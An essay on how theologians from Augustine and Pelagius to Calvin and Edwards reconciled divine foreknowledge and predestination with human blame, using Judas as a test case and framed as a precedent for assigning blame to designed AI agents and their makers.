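# Divine Creation, Predestination and Creaturely Responsibility as a Precedent for Designed AI

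## The problem of blame for beings made by an all-knowing creator

Christianity and Islam both teach that one God made everything, knows everything, and judges human beings for what they do. Since late antiquity, theologians in both religions have argued over how these teachings fit together, especially whether a person can deserve blame for an act that God foresaw, permitted or even intended. Much of the argument has been about predestination, which means God's decision, made before anyone acts, about whom to save. Some writers use the word more broadly, for God's decision about everything that happens.

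People who design AI systems face a similar question because they too deliberately create agents, have some idea of how those agents will behave, and could build different ones instead. When such an agent does harm, someone has to work out how much blame the agent can bear, if any, and how much belongs to its designers, who, unlike God, are neither all-knowing nor all-powerful.

Augustine gave the theological problem its classic Latin form in *On the Free Choice of the Will*, a dialogue with his friend Evodius. Evodius opens by asking whether God is the author of evil. Augustine separates the evil people do from the evil they suffer. God is the author of suffering insofar as it is just punishment, while each wrongdoer is the author of his own wrongdoing. But Augustine sees that a problem remains. Sins come from souls that God created, so he asks why sins are not "almost immediately traced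 back to God".

Spelled out, the puzzle rests on four claims:

1. God made human beings on purpose.
2. Before making them, God knew what each one would do.
3. God could have made different human beings, or none.
4. God justly blames some human beings for what they do.

These four claims alone do not yield a contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Divine Providence* makes the same point about the wider problem of evil, where the argument against God works only with the added premise that nothing could justify God in creating a world with evil in it. The puzzle about blame also needs added premises, and two are tempting. The first is that nobody deserves blame for an act that something else settled before he was born. The second is that anyone who knowingly makes an agent that will do wrong, when he could have made a better one, is to blame for the wrong. If God's knowledge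 or plan settles what people do, the first premise makes claim 4 look false. The second would make God a wrongdoer with no standing to blame anyone.

Most theological positions reject or narrow one of those two tempting thoughts. A few thinkers instead give up one of the four claims. Open theists, for instance, deny claim 2 because they hold that God leaves some future choices undetermined and does not know in advance how they will go.

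In Islam the problem has often taken a harder form, in which God creates people's actions as well as creating the people and foreseeing what they will do. According to the Oasis Center's *Muslims and Free Will*, theologians had to reconcile a God who creates all things, including human actions, with a just God who cannot punish people for acts imposed on them.

### The case of Judas

The New Testament story of Judas Iscariot contains nearly every element of the problem. Judas was one of the Twelve, the inner circle of Jesus's disciples. In the Gospel of John, as published by the United States Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB), Jesus chose the Twelve himself and knew from the beginning which of them would betray him. The Gospel of Matthew, also published by the USCCB, describes the betrayal. Judas asked the chief priests what they would give him, took thirty pieces of silver and began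 to look for an opportunity. At supper Jesus announced that one of those present would betray him. Later that night Judas led an armed crowd to Jesus and identified him with a kiss, the signal he had arranged. Jesus's trial and execution followed.

Jesus foretold Judas's betrayal and almost at once blamed him for it. In Matthew, Jesus says that he goes to his death as scripture has it, "but woe to that man by whom the Son of Man is betrayed", for whom it would be better never to have been born. Luke's version, also in the USCCB edition, is starker because Jesus goes "as it has been determined". Judas blamed himself too. In the USCCB's *Matthew* he returns the silver, confesses that he has sinned "in betraying innocent blood", and hangs himself. In the USCCB's *Acts of the Apostles* Judas dies in a fall, and the apostle Peter tells the other believers both that the scripture about Judas "had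 to be fulfilled" and that the money was the wages of iniquity.

Two details matter for later arguments. Luke's sentence describes Jesus's going to his death as determined, but leaves open whether God had also determined Judas's choice to bring it about. The bishops' notes on Matthew point out that the same Greek verb, "hand over", is used both for God's saving purpose and for the human malice that delivers Jesus to his enemies. God and Judas both act in the same event, but the "woe" is directed only at Judas.

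### Causing, deserving blame, deserving punishment

Judas plainly helped to cause the arrest. Whether he deserved blame for it and whether anyone could justly punish him are separate questions. Theologians and philosophers call someone blameworthy if he deserves blame for an act, regardless of who is entitled to blame him. The first book of Augustine's dialogue has cases in which causing an act, deserving blame for it and being justly punishable do not all occur together.

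Evodius mentions a soldier who kills an enemy, a judge who has a convicted criminal executed, and a man whose weapon flies off by accident. Each causes a death, but Evodius thinks none of them sins. A person can also be guilty before causing anything. In Augustine's view, a man who wants to sleep with another's wife, and would do it given the chance, is no less guilty than if he were caught in the act. Blame and punishment can be separate too. Courts condemned the apostles and martyrs, who had done no wrong. Human law lets a traveller kill a robber in self-defence, but Evodius suspects that the traveller is guilty under a stricter, hidden law, because he has shed blood for things that one can lose anyway. Augustine approves of this distinction between the two laws. A reader may well find Evodius too hard on the traveller, but a person can still be guilty without being punished, since a legal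 system can have good reasons to leave a fault alone.

In the second book of the dialogue *De libero arbitrio*, Augustine argues that both punishment and reward would be unjust if people had no free will. The contemporary philosopher Derk Pereboom, whose argument appears in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theological Determinism*, disagrees. He thinks that if God determines everything, nobody deserves blame in the basic sense, meaning simply because of the moral quality of what they did, but God might still reward and punish people to form their characters. Critics doubt that repentance would keep its meaning if this were so.

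The distinctions apply to the creator too. Everyone in the debate grants that God is a cause of Judas's existence. Being a cause of his existence doesn't by itself make God blameworthy for the betrayal, any more than it makes Judas's parents blameworthy. But his parents, unlike an all-knowing God, had no idea what he would do.

### Three ways of thinking about control

Blame seems to require that the act was in some sense up to the person. *Free Will* (Visala, 2022), an article in an encyclopaedia of theology, treats this "up-to-usness" as the root of the free will debate. It divides the threats to up-to-usness into external ones, such as God, fate or the laws of nature, and internal ones, such as uncontrollable desires or original sin. Original sin is the defect (on some views also the guilt) that humans are said to inherit from the first sin.

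Determinism is the view that prior conditions fix every event. When a wine glass falls on a stone floor, the height of the fall, the floor and the glass fix whether it breaks. A determinist thinks that a person's choice of breakfast is fixed in the same way, though by far more conditions. In natural determinism, earlier events and the laws of nature fix every event, while in theological determinism God does. A theologian can agree that God's plan "covers" everything and mean only that God foresees some events and lets them happen. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore suggests a stricter definition, drawing on the theologian John Feinberg, in which God decrees every event unconditionally, that is, on the basis of nothing outside God.

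A choice is free in the libertarian sense only if nothing beforehand determines it. Suppose a woman finds a wallet in the street. She could use the money, and she also knows whose it is. If she has libertarian freedom, she can either keep the wallet or return it, with all her beliefs and desires exactly as they are. Her motives incline her without guaranteeing what she does. Theologians have found this view attractive because it makes her responsible for a wrong choice that God merely allowed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out two objections. God gives up part of his control over the world, and it becomes hard to see how he could know a choice that nothing has yet settled.

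Compatibilism is the view that people can be free and blameworthy even if determinism is true. For example, a father gets up at midnight to collect his daughter from a party. He loves her and never considers leaving her there, and anyone who knows him could have predicted what he would do. Still, he goes because he wants to, and nobody is forcing him. The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes held roughly that a person is free so far as nothing stops him doing what he wants. But a brainwashed man can also do what he wants, so later compatibilists have added conditions, such as that the person responds to reasons or has the desires he wants to have. The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker adds that the person would still have willed the act if he had known where his wanting to will it came from. Theological compatibilism is the view that creatures can be free and blameworthy even if God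 determines what they do.

On the libertarian view, Judas is to blame only if he could have walked away from the chief priests with everything in him and around him unchanged. For a compatibilist, his blame depends on whether he wanted the silver, understood what he was selling, and acted on that desire and understanding.

### The parties

The first major dispute arose in the Latin church in the 410s. Pelagius, a British-born ascetic who taught in Rome, wanted above all to protect human freedom, and with it God's justice, since it would be unfair for God to command what people cannot do. Augustine (354–430), by then a bishop in North Africa, wanted to protect God's power to save, and held that fallen human beings cannot will the good without grace, help that God gives without owing it. A council at Carthage condemned Pelagian teaching in 418. Fergusson, in *Providence*, sees Augustine moving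 towards a more compatibilist position during the controversy.

Among Muslims, the Mu'tazilites, a school that tradition traces to Wasil ibn Ata (699–748), put God's justice first. They argued that if God created a man's unbelief while commanding him to believe, God would wrong him by punishing it, so humans must produce their own acts by a power that God has given them. Al-Ash'ari (about 874–936) began as a Mu'tazilite and then turned against the school. *Ash‘ariyya and Mu‘tazila* (Robinson 1998) describes the school named after him as a reaction against Mu'tazilite rationalism and as the foremost theological school in Sunni Islam. The Ash'arites most wanted to protect God's power. They held that God alone creates, including human acts, but that the human "acquires" the act and answers for it.

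Thomas Aquinas (1225–1274), an Italian Dominican friar, tried to defend God's universal power without turning creatures into puppets. He held that everything falls under God's plan, and that every cause in nature is a secondary cause that depends on God as the primary one. Fergusson notes that this view is strongly determinist in tendency, while Aquinas's writing on human freedom and prayer tends the other way. Scholars still disagree about his overall position. Some of his modern followers say that God settles what we do but deny that God is a "cause" in the sense that creatures are.

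John Calvin (1509–1564), the French reformer who led the church in Geneva, cared most about God's sovereignty. He denied that God merely permits wicked acts, and he taught that God decided from eternity who would be saved and who would not. Theological determinism is still associated chiefly with the Reformed churches that trace their origins to him.

In a book published in 1588, the Spanish Jesuit Luis de Molina (1535–1600) tried to reconcile libertarian freedom with God's complete knowledge. He proposed that God knows, before deciding what to create, what every possible free creature would do in every possible situation. He called this middle knowledge. Like God's knowledge of necessary truths, it does not depend on God's will, but the facts it covers could have been different.

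Jonathan Edwards (1703–1758), a minister in colonial New England, published the most elaborate Calvinist defence of blame, *Freedom of the Will*, in 1754. His opponents thought that people could be praised or blamed only if their wills determined themselves. Edwards wanted to defend God's foreknowledge and sovereignty, so he argued that people can be blamed even for acts that these make necessary, such as Judas's betrayal.

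### An order of judgement

These writers often fail to address each other's arguments because they start in different places. Pelagius begins from what people can do, and Calvin from what God wills. It helps to ask first about the made agent and then about its maker. A made agent is any being that acts and that someone, its maker, brought into existence on purpose. In theology, a made agent is a creature.

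To judge Judas, one asks what nature he was given, what defect he inherited, what help God offered or withheld, and what he could do with all of this. If he was unable to refuse the silver, the kind of inability matters, because greed does not usually excuse a man the way being tied to a chair does.

The inquiry turns to God only after this, and it has four parts. What did God know about the betrayal in advance, and did that knowledge deprive Judas of anything? Did God choose to create this man, in this situation, when others were available who would have stayed loyal? Did God want the betrayal, or want only the good that came of it and tolerate the rest? What did God do when Judas acted? Possible answers range from keeping him alive to creating the act itself. A maker might be judged well on some of these questions and badly on others, which is a reason not to combine them into a single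 question about whether God was "responsible".

The last question is how to divide the blame, and blaming one party need not reduce the blame on the other. When a client hires a killer, a court can find both fully guilty. So finding the maker at fault would not by itself clear the made agent. It might, however, take away the maker's right to complain, just as a client who hired a killer is badly placed to reproach him for the murder, even if the killer deserves reproach.

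## What the creature was given: Augustine and the Pelagians on defect, grace and merit

Augustine and Pelagius agreed that God gave human beings everything they started with, but disagreed about how much that was and whether people still have it. Blaming Judas for taking the silver is fairly simple if he had all he needed to refuse it, but if he inherited a will that could not refuse, blaming him requires an explanation of why that defect counts against him.

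Most of what Pelagius wrote about free will is lost. Augustine copied out passages to refute them, and an old history of the controversy on The Gospel Truth, a Christian website, draws on those fragments. Augustine says he quotes at length so that nobody can accuse him of twisting Pelagius's words, but he still chose which words to quote. A few of Pelagius's other writings survive independently, including a letter of advice to Demetrias, a young Roman noblewoman who had taken a vow of virginity.

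### Ability, willing and doing

The main fragment of Pelagius is in Augustine's *On the Grace of Christ, and on Original Sin (Book I)*. Pelagius divides a good act into being able to do it, willing it and doing it. The ability is part of human nature and comes from God alone. Nobody can lose it, even by never using it. The willing and the doing come from the person. In Pelagius's example, God gives us eyes that can see, but we decide whether to use them well or badly.

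This division keeps blame with the wrongdoer, because God supplied only an ability that the wrongdoer could equally have used for a good act. On this account, Judas still had the God-given ability to stay loyal when he went to the chief priests. Pelagius first credits the human being for a good act, then corrects himself and credits God too, who gave the ability and continually helps it.

Pelagius also held that a human being can live without sin. He meant only that it is possible, and *The Council of Carthage (417-418) Condemns Pelagianism* (2025), an article on a Catholic blog, traces the claim to his view that God commands nothing impossible. In the letter to Demetrias, Pelagius pictures people protesting that the commandments are too hard for frail flesh. He thinks they are accusing God of a double ignorance, as though God had forgotten what he made and did not know what he was ordering.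 Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. God commands people not to sin.
2. A just God does not command what people are unable to do.
3. So people are able not to sin.

Augustine agrees in *On Grace and Free Will* that God's commands would be useless to people who had no free choice. But "able" in the second step could mean able alone or able with help. A father can fairly tell his small son to lift a heavy box if the father is ready to take the other end. Augustine thinks God can likewise command what people could never do by themselves, because he also tells them to pray for help. The example works less well if the father has two sons and helps only one of them, a difficulty Augustine's critics quickly saw.

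### Augustine's reply

Pelagius accepted grace, in which he included the forgiveness of sins, the commandments, Christ's example and the promise of future rewards. Augustine noticed that these all inform or encourage people but don't directly change what they want. He wanted Pelagius to acknowledge a grace by which wisdom is "not only revealed, but also loved". A man who drinks too much may know exactly what drinking is doing to him, and another warning won't help him much if he would still rather have the drink.

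Augustine also found the threefold division odd because it seemed to imply that God's contribution, the ability, needs constant assistance, while our contributions are strong enough to need none. He cites Paul's letter to the Philippians against it, which says that God works in people both the willing and the doing. SermonIndex's *Augustine the Pelagian Controversy*, an older essay, compares Pelagius's human being to a machine so well made that its maker never has to interfere with it, whereas Augustine thought human nature had become defective.

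Augustine describes Adam's fall most fully in *On Rebuke and Grace* (426 or 427). In his account, God made Adam with a good will and gave him help that he needed to stay good but was free to abandon. Augustine compares this help to food. A man cannot live without food, but having it will not keep him alive if he is determined to die. Adam could have stayed good if he had wanted to, and the fault for not wanting to was entirely his.

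It is hard to see why someone with a good will would stop wanting what is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sin in Christian Thought* (2021) describes two kinds of answer. Katherin Rogers finds one in Anselm, an eleventh-century theologian, for whom the first sinner willed wrongly simply because he willed it, and nothing further caused the choice. Scott MacDonald finds the other in Augustine, whom he reads as saying that the first sinners knew that God was the highest good but failed to attend to what they knew. This explains a little more, but it leaves open why they failed to attend.

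Augustine holds that Adam's descendants inherit a damaged will. They still choose willingly, but without grace they choose only among sins, some worse than others. Grace must therefore do more for them than it did for Adam, because it must cause them to will the good. Augustine denies that this is force. When God made David king, he moved the hearts of the warriors who came to support David, yet they came gladly and by their own decision, not in chains.

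That sounds like a kind of compatibilism, and another text on The Gospel Truth connects it with the experience of prayer. Christians who ask God to change their hearts do not feel overruled when he does. Scholars still disagree about Augustine's view of free will, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Augustine himself admitted that the subject was treacherous, because defending free will seems to deny grace and asserting grace seems to do away with free will.

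Augustine also has to change the meaning of merit, which is what a creature earns by its own good acts. He keeps the word, and in a letter about the dispute he asks how God could judge the world if nobody deserved anything, good or bad. But he holds that grace must make a person good before that person can deserve a reward. In a chapter of *On Grace and Free Will* published by Bible Hub, he therefore tells anyone who boasts of merits of his own, "It is His own gifts that God crowns, not your merits". Evil deserts belong to the sinner alone, since Augustine regards evil as a lack of good, which nobody has to supply. Pelagius had given people both the credit and the blame for what they did with their ability, whereas Augustine leaves them the blame and traces the credit back to God.

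Later theologians arranged Augustine's account of the will into four successive states:

| State | What the will can do | God's help |
|---|---|---|
| Adam before the fall | Can sin and can avoid sin | Lets him stay good if he wants to |
| Fallen, without grace | Cannot avoid sin | Absent, as a penalty for sin |
| Under grace in this life | Can will the good, but still struggles and commits lesser sins | Brings about the good willing itself |
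| The saints in heaven | Cannot sin | Makes their goodness permanent |

Augustine calls the last state the freest, though it may look like the least free, because a will that cannot serve sin has lost nothing worth having. Many people would say the same of a mother who could not bring herself to hurt her child. But an opponent will ask why the inability to do good should be slavery if freedom can survive the inability to do evil. Augustine answers that freedom is for willing the good, and that the ability to choose either way was only its first and lesser form.

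### The monks of Hadrumetum

In the 420s the quarrel reached a monastery at Hadrumetum, on the coast of what is now Tunisia. According to the first of the *Two Letters Written by Augustine to Valentinus and the Monks of Adrumetum*, two young men from the community, Cresconius and Felix, came to tell Augustine that some of their brothers preached grace in a way that denied free will. These brothers even denied that God would judge people by their works. Augustine sent back *On Grace and Free Will*, and warned in a second letter that denying judgement by works was as great an error as thinking that people earn grace.

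Augustine then heard that someone at Hadrumetum had concluded that superiors should tell the monks what to do and pray that they would do it, but should not rebuke them when they failed. Augustine states the objection to rebuke forcefully. The monk asks how it can be his fault that he lacks what only God can give and God has not given him. He admits that he would deserve a rebuke if he could have given himself the love of God, or if God had offered it and he had refused. But since God prepares the will as well, the monk argues, his superiors should ask God to give him the will instead of blaming him for not having it.

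Augustine first argues that rebuke is useful. Shame may make the monk pray harder, and God may use it to change him. Nobody knows which sinners God has chosen to save, so a superior should rebuke them all, out of love, and leave the result to God. This is sensible advice, but it doesn't show that the monk is at fault. A coach who shouts at an exhausted runner may make him run faster even if he was already doing his best.

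He also accuses the objectors of inconsistency. If rebuke is pointless because God can correct people without it, then instruction and prayer are pointless for the same reason. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks human effort useless, but the monk's complaint was that rebuke, unlike instruction and prayer, accuses him of something.

So the argument depends on Augustine's claim that the monk is at fault. He argues that a monk without grace is at fault because God made humanity upright and humanity corrupted itself, and a corruption that everyone shares is still each person's own. A monk who received grace and relapsed has even less excuse, because he lost it by his own free choice.

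The monk can answer that he received faith but not perseverance, the further gift of keeping faith to the end. Augustine agrees that perseverance is God's gift but still holds the monk responsible, because he turned from good to evil by his own will and could have kept to what he had learned if he had wanted to. But elsewhere in the treatise, Augustine says that human wills are now so weak that they would give way even with the kind of help Adam had. The monk could have persevered if he had wanted to, but he needed a gift to keep wanting to, and he did not get it. Augustine can justify holding him responsible only if wanting the wrong thing is enough for blame, wherever the wanting came from, or if the monk was already guilty through Adam, and he believes both.

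The second of these matters most for people whom God has not chosen to save. Augustine concedes that for them a rebuke may turn out to be a punishment rather than a medicine. Its usefulness to them can't then justify it, so the justification must be that they deserve it.

### Guilt for a defect that nobody chose

Julian, bishop of Eclanum in southern Italy, refused to endorse the condemnation of Pelagius in 418 and lost his post. He became Augustine's most persistent critic, and Augustine died in 430 before finishing a second long reply to him. Julian's writings, like those of Pelagius, survive mostly in Augustine's quotations.

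Julian asked how sin could get into a newborn child. He argued that the child has done nothing, its parents did nothing wrong by having it within marriage, and God does nothing wrong by creating it. If human nature is sinful, he reasoned, then either God makes sinful things or someone else makes human beings. Julian thought that Augustine was slipping back towards the Manichees, the sect of his youth, who blamed evil on a second power opposed to God.

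He also quoted Augustine against himself. As a younger man Augustine had defined sin as willing what justice forbids when one is free to refrain, and a baby has willed no such thing. Augustine replied that the definition fitted Adam's sin. He held that Adam's descendants inherit something that is both a sin and the penalty for one, because they were somehow in Adam when he sinned. Augustine relied on a Latin version of Paul's letter to the Romans in which death came to everyone through the one man "in whom all sinned". Most modern translations have "because all sinned", which gives him much less support.

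Augustine also asked Julian why a just God allows babies to fall ill, suffer and die if they are innocent. Julian needed an answer, but a baby can suffer for many reasons other than deserving it. Even if Adam's sin were the cause, the baby might be a victim of that sin rather than guilty of it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts modern philosophers' accounts of how Adam's guilt could be ours into two families. Federalists think that Adam represented humanity, so God counts his guilt as everyone's. Realists think that Adam and his descendants are really united. Jonathan Edwards was an unusual realist who held that we are one with Adam because God decides to treat us as one. Representation seems to me easier to understand than real unity but less successful as an explanation. When a director signs a bad contract, the shareholders may lose their money, but they don't become guilty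 of his recklessness.

Michael Rea traces much of the resistance to the principle that a person is responsible for a state of affairs only if he could have prevented it. It seems that nobody born after Adam could have prevented Adam's sin, and that nobody born corrupt could have prevented his own corruption. If so, nobody is guilty of either. Rea keeps the principle and looks for ways to deny the other premises. One of his proposals uses the idea that persons have parts spread out over time, as a road has parts along its length, to make sense of our unity with Adam. The proposal is ingenious, but it relies on substantial metaphysical assumptions.

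Very few philosophers now defend inherited guilt. The encyclopedia lists many who accept only inherited corruption, and attributes the same position to the Catholic Church's catechism and much of Eastern Orthodoxy. On this view, which Julian would have regarded as a large concession, people suffer from what Adam did but deserve blame only for their own sins.

### Is sin inevitable?

Even if people do not inherit guilt, it is not obvious why they should be blamed for their own sins if the corruption guarantees that they will sin. Timpe (2023), in *The Inevitability of Sin*, begins with a distinction he takes from Paul Copan: no particular sin is inevitable, but over a lifetime of opportunities everyone commits some sin.

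Suppose that a woman has a 99 per cent chance of resisting each temptation, independently of the others. Her chance of resisting a thousand temptations in a row is about one in 23,000. She could have resisted each sin she committed, but a sinless life was very unlikely. Richard Swinburne's view is close to this, since he calls sin "almost unavoidable". The traditional doctrine makes the stronger claim that a sinless life will not happen.

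W. Paul Franks argues that people who believe in libertarian freedom cannot make the stronger claim that a person will inevitably sin at some point even though no particular sin is inevitable. He imagines someone who makes only one morally significant choice in her life. If she inevitably sins at some point, she inevitably sins in that choice, which contradicts the claim that no particular sin is inevitable.

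Timpe replies that inevitability need not cover every possible case. He borrows from the philosopher David Lewis, who explained claims about what would have happened in terms of possible worlds, or complete ways things might have gone. Timpe considers the worlds where a person has original sin and acts freely. She inevitably sins if she commits at least one sin in all of those worlds that are most like the actual one. Franks's woman with a single choice may belong to a world too unlike ours to be among them.

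The argument then depends on which facts a world must share with ours to count as similar. A theological determinist can count God's decision that everyone will sin at least once among these facts, although that invites the charge that God is the author of sin. Molinists can include facts about what each person would freely do, if those facts happen to entail that everyone sins at some point. Timpe rejects Molinism himself, and he offers other libertarians only a framework. He admits that they still need a reason, independent of the result they want, for treating the worlds where people sin as the relevant ones. So he has shown that Franks's contradiction can be avoided, but he has not explained why every free person would sin at least once.

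Libertarians can also hold people responsible for inevitable acts if those people helped make them inevitable, for example by lying so often that they can no longer stop. But to apply this to original sin, they would have to say that each of us helped form the character we inherited, which brings back the problem of how we could have been involved in what Adam did.

### Help for some and not for others

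Peter and Judas both failed Jesus on the same night. Peter denied knowing him, wept and became a leader of the church. According to Augustine, Peter recovered because Christ had prayed that his faith would not fail, and such a prayer could not go unanswered, since God prepares the will. Augustine thinks Christ chose the other apostles in mercy and Judas in judgement, for "a work for which he was fitted". This raises the question of whether Judas would also have recovered if Christ had prayed for him in the same way.

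Augustine answers that nobody had a right to the help. All humanity stood justly condemned in Adam, so God wrongs no one by leaving some people where they are, and those he rescues have received a gift. This defence works only if the original condemnation was just. It also does not explain why God chose one person and not another, and Augustine says that he does not know.

Augustine thinks his opponents have the same problem. Some Christians live well for years and then fall away. God knew this would happen and could have let them die first. Even people who make perseverance depend on free will must explain why he let some of them live long enough to be lost. This is a fair point, because the Pelagians did not deny that God knew the future. But they held that God gave everyone enough ability to stay good, whereas Augustine's God leaves some people without the help they need to do so.

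Julian held that justice gives each person his due, without fraud and without favour, and he thought Augustine's God showed favouritism. The case of infants troubled him most. By Augustine's own account, some babies of Christian parents die before anyone can baptise them and are shut out of God's kingdom, while some babies of unbelievers are baptised and enter it, though neither group has done anything good or bad. Augustine uses the example to show that God's choices do not follow human merit. That conclusion holds if one accepts the example, but many readers will take the example as a reason to reject the theory.

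Augustine is hardly more lenient toward adults who never heard the gospel. He allows that a person who sins in ignorance deserves less punishment than one who knows better, but he does not accept that even simple ignorance removes all punishment. He suggests that when Paul says God wants everyone to be saved, "everyone" means people of every kind.

### What Carthage and Orange accepted

The Western church adopted much of this, but not all. Caelestius, an associate of Pelagius, had already faced questions at Carthage about the claim that Adam's sin harmed only Adam. Augustine's *A Treatise on the Grace of Christ, and on Original Sin* preserves part of the record, in which Caelestius says he is unsure whether sin passes from parent to child because he has heard different opinions.

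A council of bishops met at Carthage on 1 May 418. *Canon CVIII*, in the online Christian classics library CCEL, names Aurelius, the bishop of Carthage, as its president. The bishops condemned anyone who taught that Adam would have died even if he had not sinned, according to CCEL, and anyone who denied that newborn babies have a sin from Adam that baptism must wash away, according to *Canon CX*. *The Synod of Carthage* reports that they also declared that grace not only forgives past sins and teaches people their duty, but also helps them not to sin again and gives them the desire to do what they should.

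The bishops at Carthage did not rule on predestination. One very old manuscript adds a condemnation of those who imagine a happy middle place for unbaptised babies, but *Canon CX* notes that the passage is missing from the Greek text and from an early Latin collection, so it is uncertain whether the council approved the condemnation.

A century later, the argument was about whether God or the human being takes the first step. Some theologians in southern Gaul, whom later writers called Semi-Pelagians, accepted that Adam's fall had damaged human nature but thought that people could still reach out for God's help on their own. On 3 July 529, fourteen bishops met at Orange under Caesarius of Arles (Catholic Online) and rejected this view. The bishops insisted that even the wish to believe is a gift of grace, and they agreed with Augustine that good works deserve a reward and that grace must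 come first to make them possible (*The Council of Orange*, Fordham University).

But the bishops did not accept all of Augustine's system. They taught that all baptised people can, with Christ's help, do what salvation requires if they are willing to work at it. They cursed anyone who thought God predestines people to evil. The church history on CCEL calls the result a moderate Augustinianism, which accepts his teaching on sin and grace without absolute predestination. The bishops' declaration remained influential for a long time, and *Orange, Councils of* mentions that the Council of Trent drew on it in the sixteenth century.

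The Council of Orange made the Hadrumetum problem easier for baptised monks by teaching that they had all the help they needed, but it did much less for everyone else. If even the first wish for faith is a gift, people who never have that wish can still ask why God did not give it to them, and the bishops offered no answer.

### Inherited defects and built-in ones

Pelagius and Augustine both held that a created agent can deserve blame even though its maker gave it all its powers. Pelagius's reason was that the agent decides how to use those powers. Augustine held that the agent can deserve blame even when it can no longer use them well, but only because of how it came to be in that condition.

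In *On Rebuke and Grace*, Augustine says that if God had made the first humans or the angels without the help they needed to stay good, they "would not have fallen by their own fault". Lacking that help is a penalty only after someone who had enough of it has sinned. People often overlook this condition and cite Augustine as an authority for blaming a creature for whatever is wrong with it, including faults that its maker put there. Anyone who wants to blame a made agent for a defect on Augustine's terms must identify an earlier time when the agent, or someone whose guilt it really shares, was in good order and could have stayed that way. Otherwise, by his principle, the agent is not to blame.

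## Which kinds of inability excuse: natural and moral necessity in Reformed thought

The monk at Hadrumetum complained that he could not persevere because God had not given him the will to do it. Augustine relied on Adam's fall to explain why this inability did not excuse him. Calvin and Edwards also believed in the fall, but they developed an answer that depends on it much less. They thought that whether an inability excuses someone depends on whether he lacks the power to act or only the will. A man who cannot swim does nothing wrong by failing to rescue someone who is drowning, but a strong swimmer does wrong if he lets them drown because he cannot bring himself to care.

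### Calvin on necessity and compulsion

Calvin, in *John Calvin's Institutes Of The Christian Religion, Book 2 (Complete)*, agrees with Augustine that people without grace cannot will the good, but insists that they still sin voluntarily. He thinks that anyone who finds this harsh has confused necessity with compulsion. An agent acts by necessity if he cannot do anything else, and under compulsion if an outside force drives him against his will.

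Calvin uses God and the devil to argue that an act can be both necessary and voluntary. God cannot do evil, and the devil, since his fall, can do nothing else. Calvin imagines a mocker objecting that God deserves little praise for a goodness he is forced into, and replies that God's own boundless goodness, rather than any violent impulse, keeps him from evil. Christians praise God and blame the devil, though neither could act otherwise, so Calvin sees no reason why necessity should make human sin less voluntary. He holds that fallen people still have a will, but an unsound one, and that their own passions carry them into sin.

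In a passage reproduced in Scriptural Mormonism's *John Calvin Responding to Albert Pighius* (2026), Calvin answers a Catholic critic who argues that if the wicked are in God's hands as a sword is in a murderer's, punishing them makes no more sense than punishing the sword. Calvin replies that the wicked, unlike a sword, act wilfully and deliberately. Judas, for example, betrayed Jesus because he wanted the silver.

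This is a good reply to the comparison, but God and the devil are awkward examples for Calvin's purpose. Nobody gave God his nature and the devil ruined his own, so neither began with a bad will that someone else had given him. In a later chapter, Calvin relies on Augustine's view that everyone shares the guilt of Adam's revolt, so nobody can plead the resulting necessity as an excuse. A reader who rejects inherited guilt is left with only the claim that sinners act voluntarily.

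Calvin also mentions the elect angels, who cannot turn away from the good but still have wills. In *Confession of a Reformed Philosopher*, John Wingard makes a similar point about the saints in heaven, who cannot sin. Anyone who thinks that moral agents must be able to do otherwise has to say either that the saints can still sin or that they are no longer moral agents. A libertarian can answer that the saints helped form their settled characters through earlier free choices. That answer doesn't work for God, who has always been good.

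### Edwards's two kinds of necessity

Edwards made the distinction part of a general theory of choice. In *Freedom of the Will* (2006, Jonathan Bennett's modern English version), he defines the will as the power by which the mind chooses, and argues that the strongest motive always determines it. A motive is everything that, taken together, moves a person towards a choice, and the strongest is the one that looks most inviting to that person at the time.

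Edwards gives the example of a drunkard with his liquor in front of him. The drunkard may believe that the misery to come will be worse than going without a drink now. But he has to decide whether to drink now, and if he drinks, it is because drinking now appeals to him more than not drinking. This can look true by definition, as if "strongest motive" just meant the one that wins. Edwards tries to avoid that by measuring a motive's strength as its tendency to move the will before the choice, though it is hard to see how anyone could check this before the drunkard acts.

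Edwards defines natural and moral necessity in the section *Of the Distinction of Natural and Moral Necessity, and Inability*. Natural necessity comes from natural causes, without any choice. For example, people feel pain when wounded, see what is in front of their open eyes, accept that two and two make four once they understand the words, and fall when nothing holds them up. Moral necessity comes from a person's inclinations and motives, and a vicious habit can produce it as well as a virtuous one.

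Edwards says that moral necessity "may be as absolute as natural necessity". He knew that other writers used the phrase to mean high probability, and he rejected that usage. Everyone admits, he argues, that a strong inclination is hard to resist and that a stronger one is harder. Human strength is limited. A man with twenty degrees of strength can overcome ten degrees of difficulty, but if the difficulty rises to thirty and his strength stays the same, he will certainly fail. So at least some inclinations could be strong enough to guarantee a choice. Edwards believes that the strongest motive guarantees every choice, but this argument does not depend on that larger claim.

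Edwards distinguishes moral from natural necessity by what each connects. Moral necessity links a habit or motive to an act of will, and natural necessity links things such as a wound and pain. The connection between cause and effect can be equally strong in both.

### Could he do it if he willed?

Edwards distinguishes two kinds of inability in the same way. We are naturally unable to do something when we "cannot do it if we will", because something outside the will prevents us, whether a defect of understanding or an obstacle in the body or surroundings. We are morally unable to do something when we lack the inclination or when a contrary inclination is too strong.

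His examples of moral inability include good people as well as bad. A child who loves his parents may be unable to kill his father. A drunkard may, in certain circumstances, be unable to resist strong drink. A very malicious man may be unable to do his enemy a kindness, or even to wish him well. Nobody thinks less of the child for being unable to kill his father, and it would be odd to think better of the malicious man for being unable to be kind, since he seems, if anything, worse the more malice rules him.

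Edwards even thinks "inability" is the wrong word for such cases. In ordinary speech, people say a man can't do something when he might try and fail. But the drunkard can keep the cup from his mouth if he chooses to, however strong his appetite. Edwards says nothing is missing "but a will".

Suppose an old man has fallen in a yard and is calling for help. One neighbour wants to go to him but is chained to a wall. Another is sitting beside an open door, but he hates helping people, and has hated it for so long that nobody who knows him expects him to get up. Suppose also that both are equally certain not to come.

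Edwards's test is whether each neighbour would help if he were willing. The chained man is willing but still cannot help the old man in the yard, so his inability is natural and excuses him. The other man would stand up and walk outside if he were willing, so his inability is moral, and Edwards does not accept it as an excuse. By the same test, Judas was able to refuse the silver, because he was physically able to walk away and had enough sense to know what he was selling.

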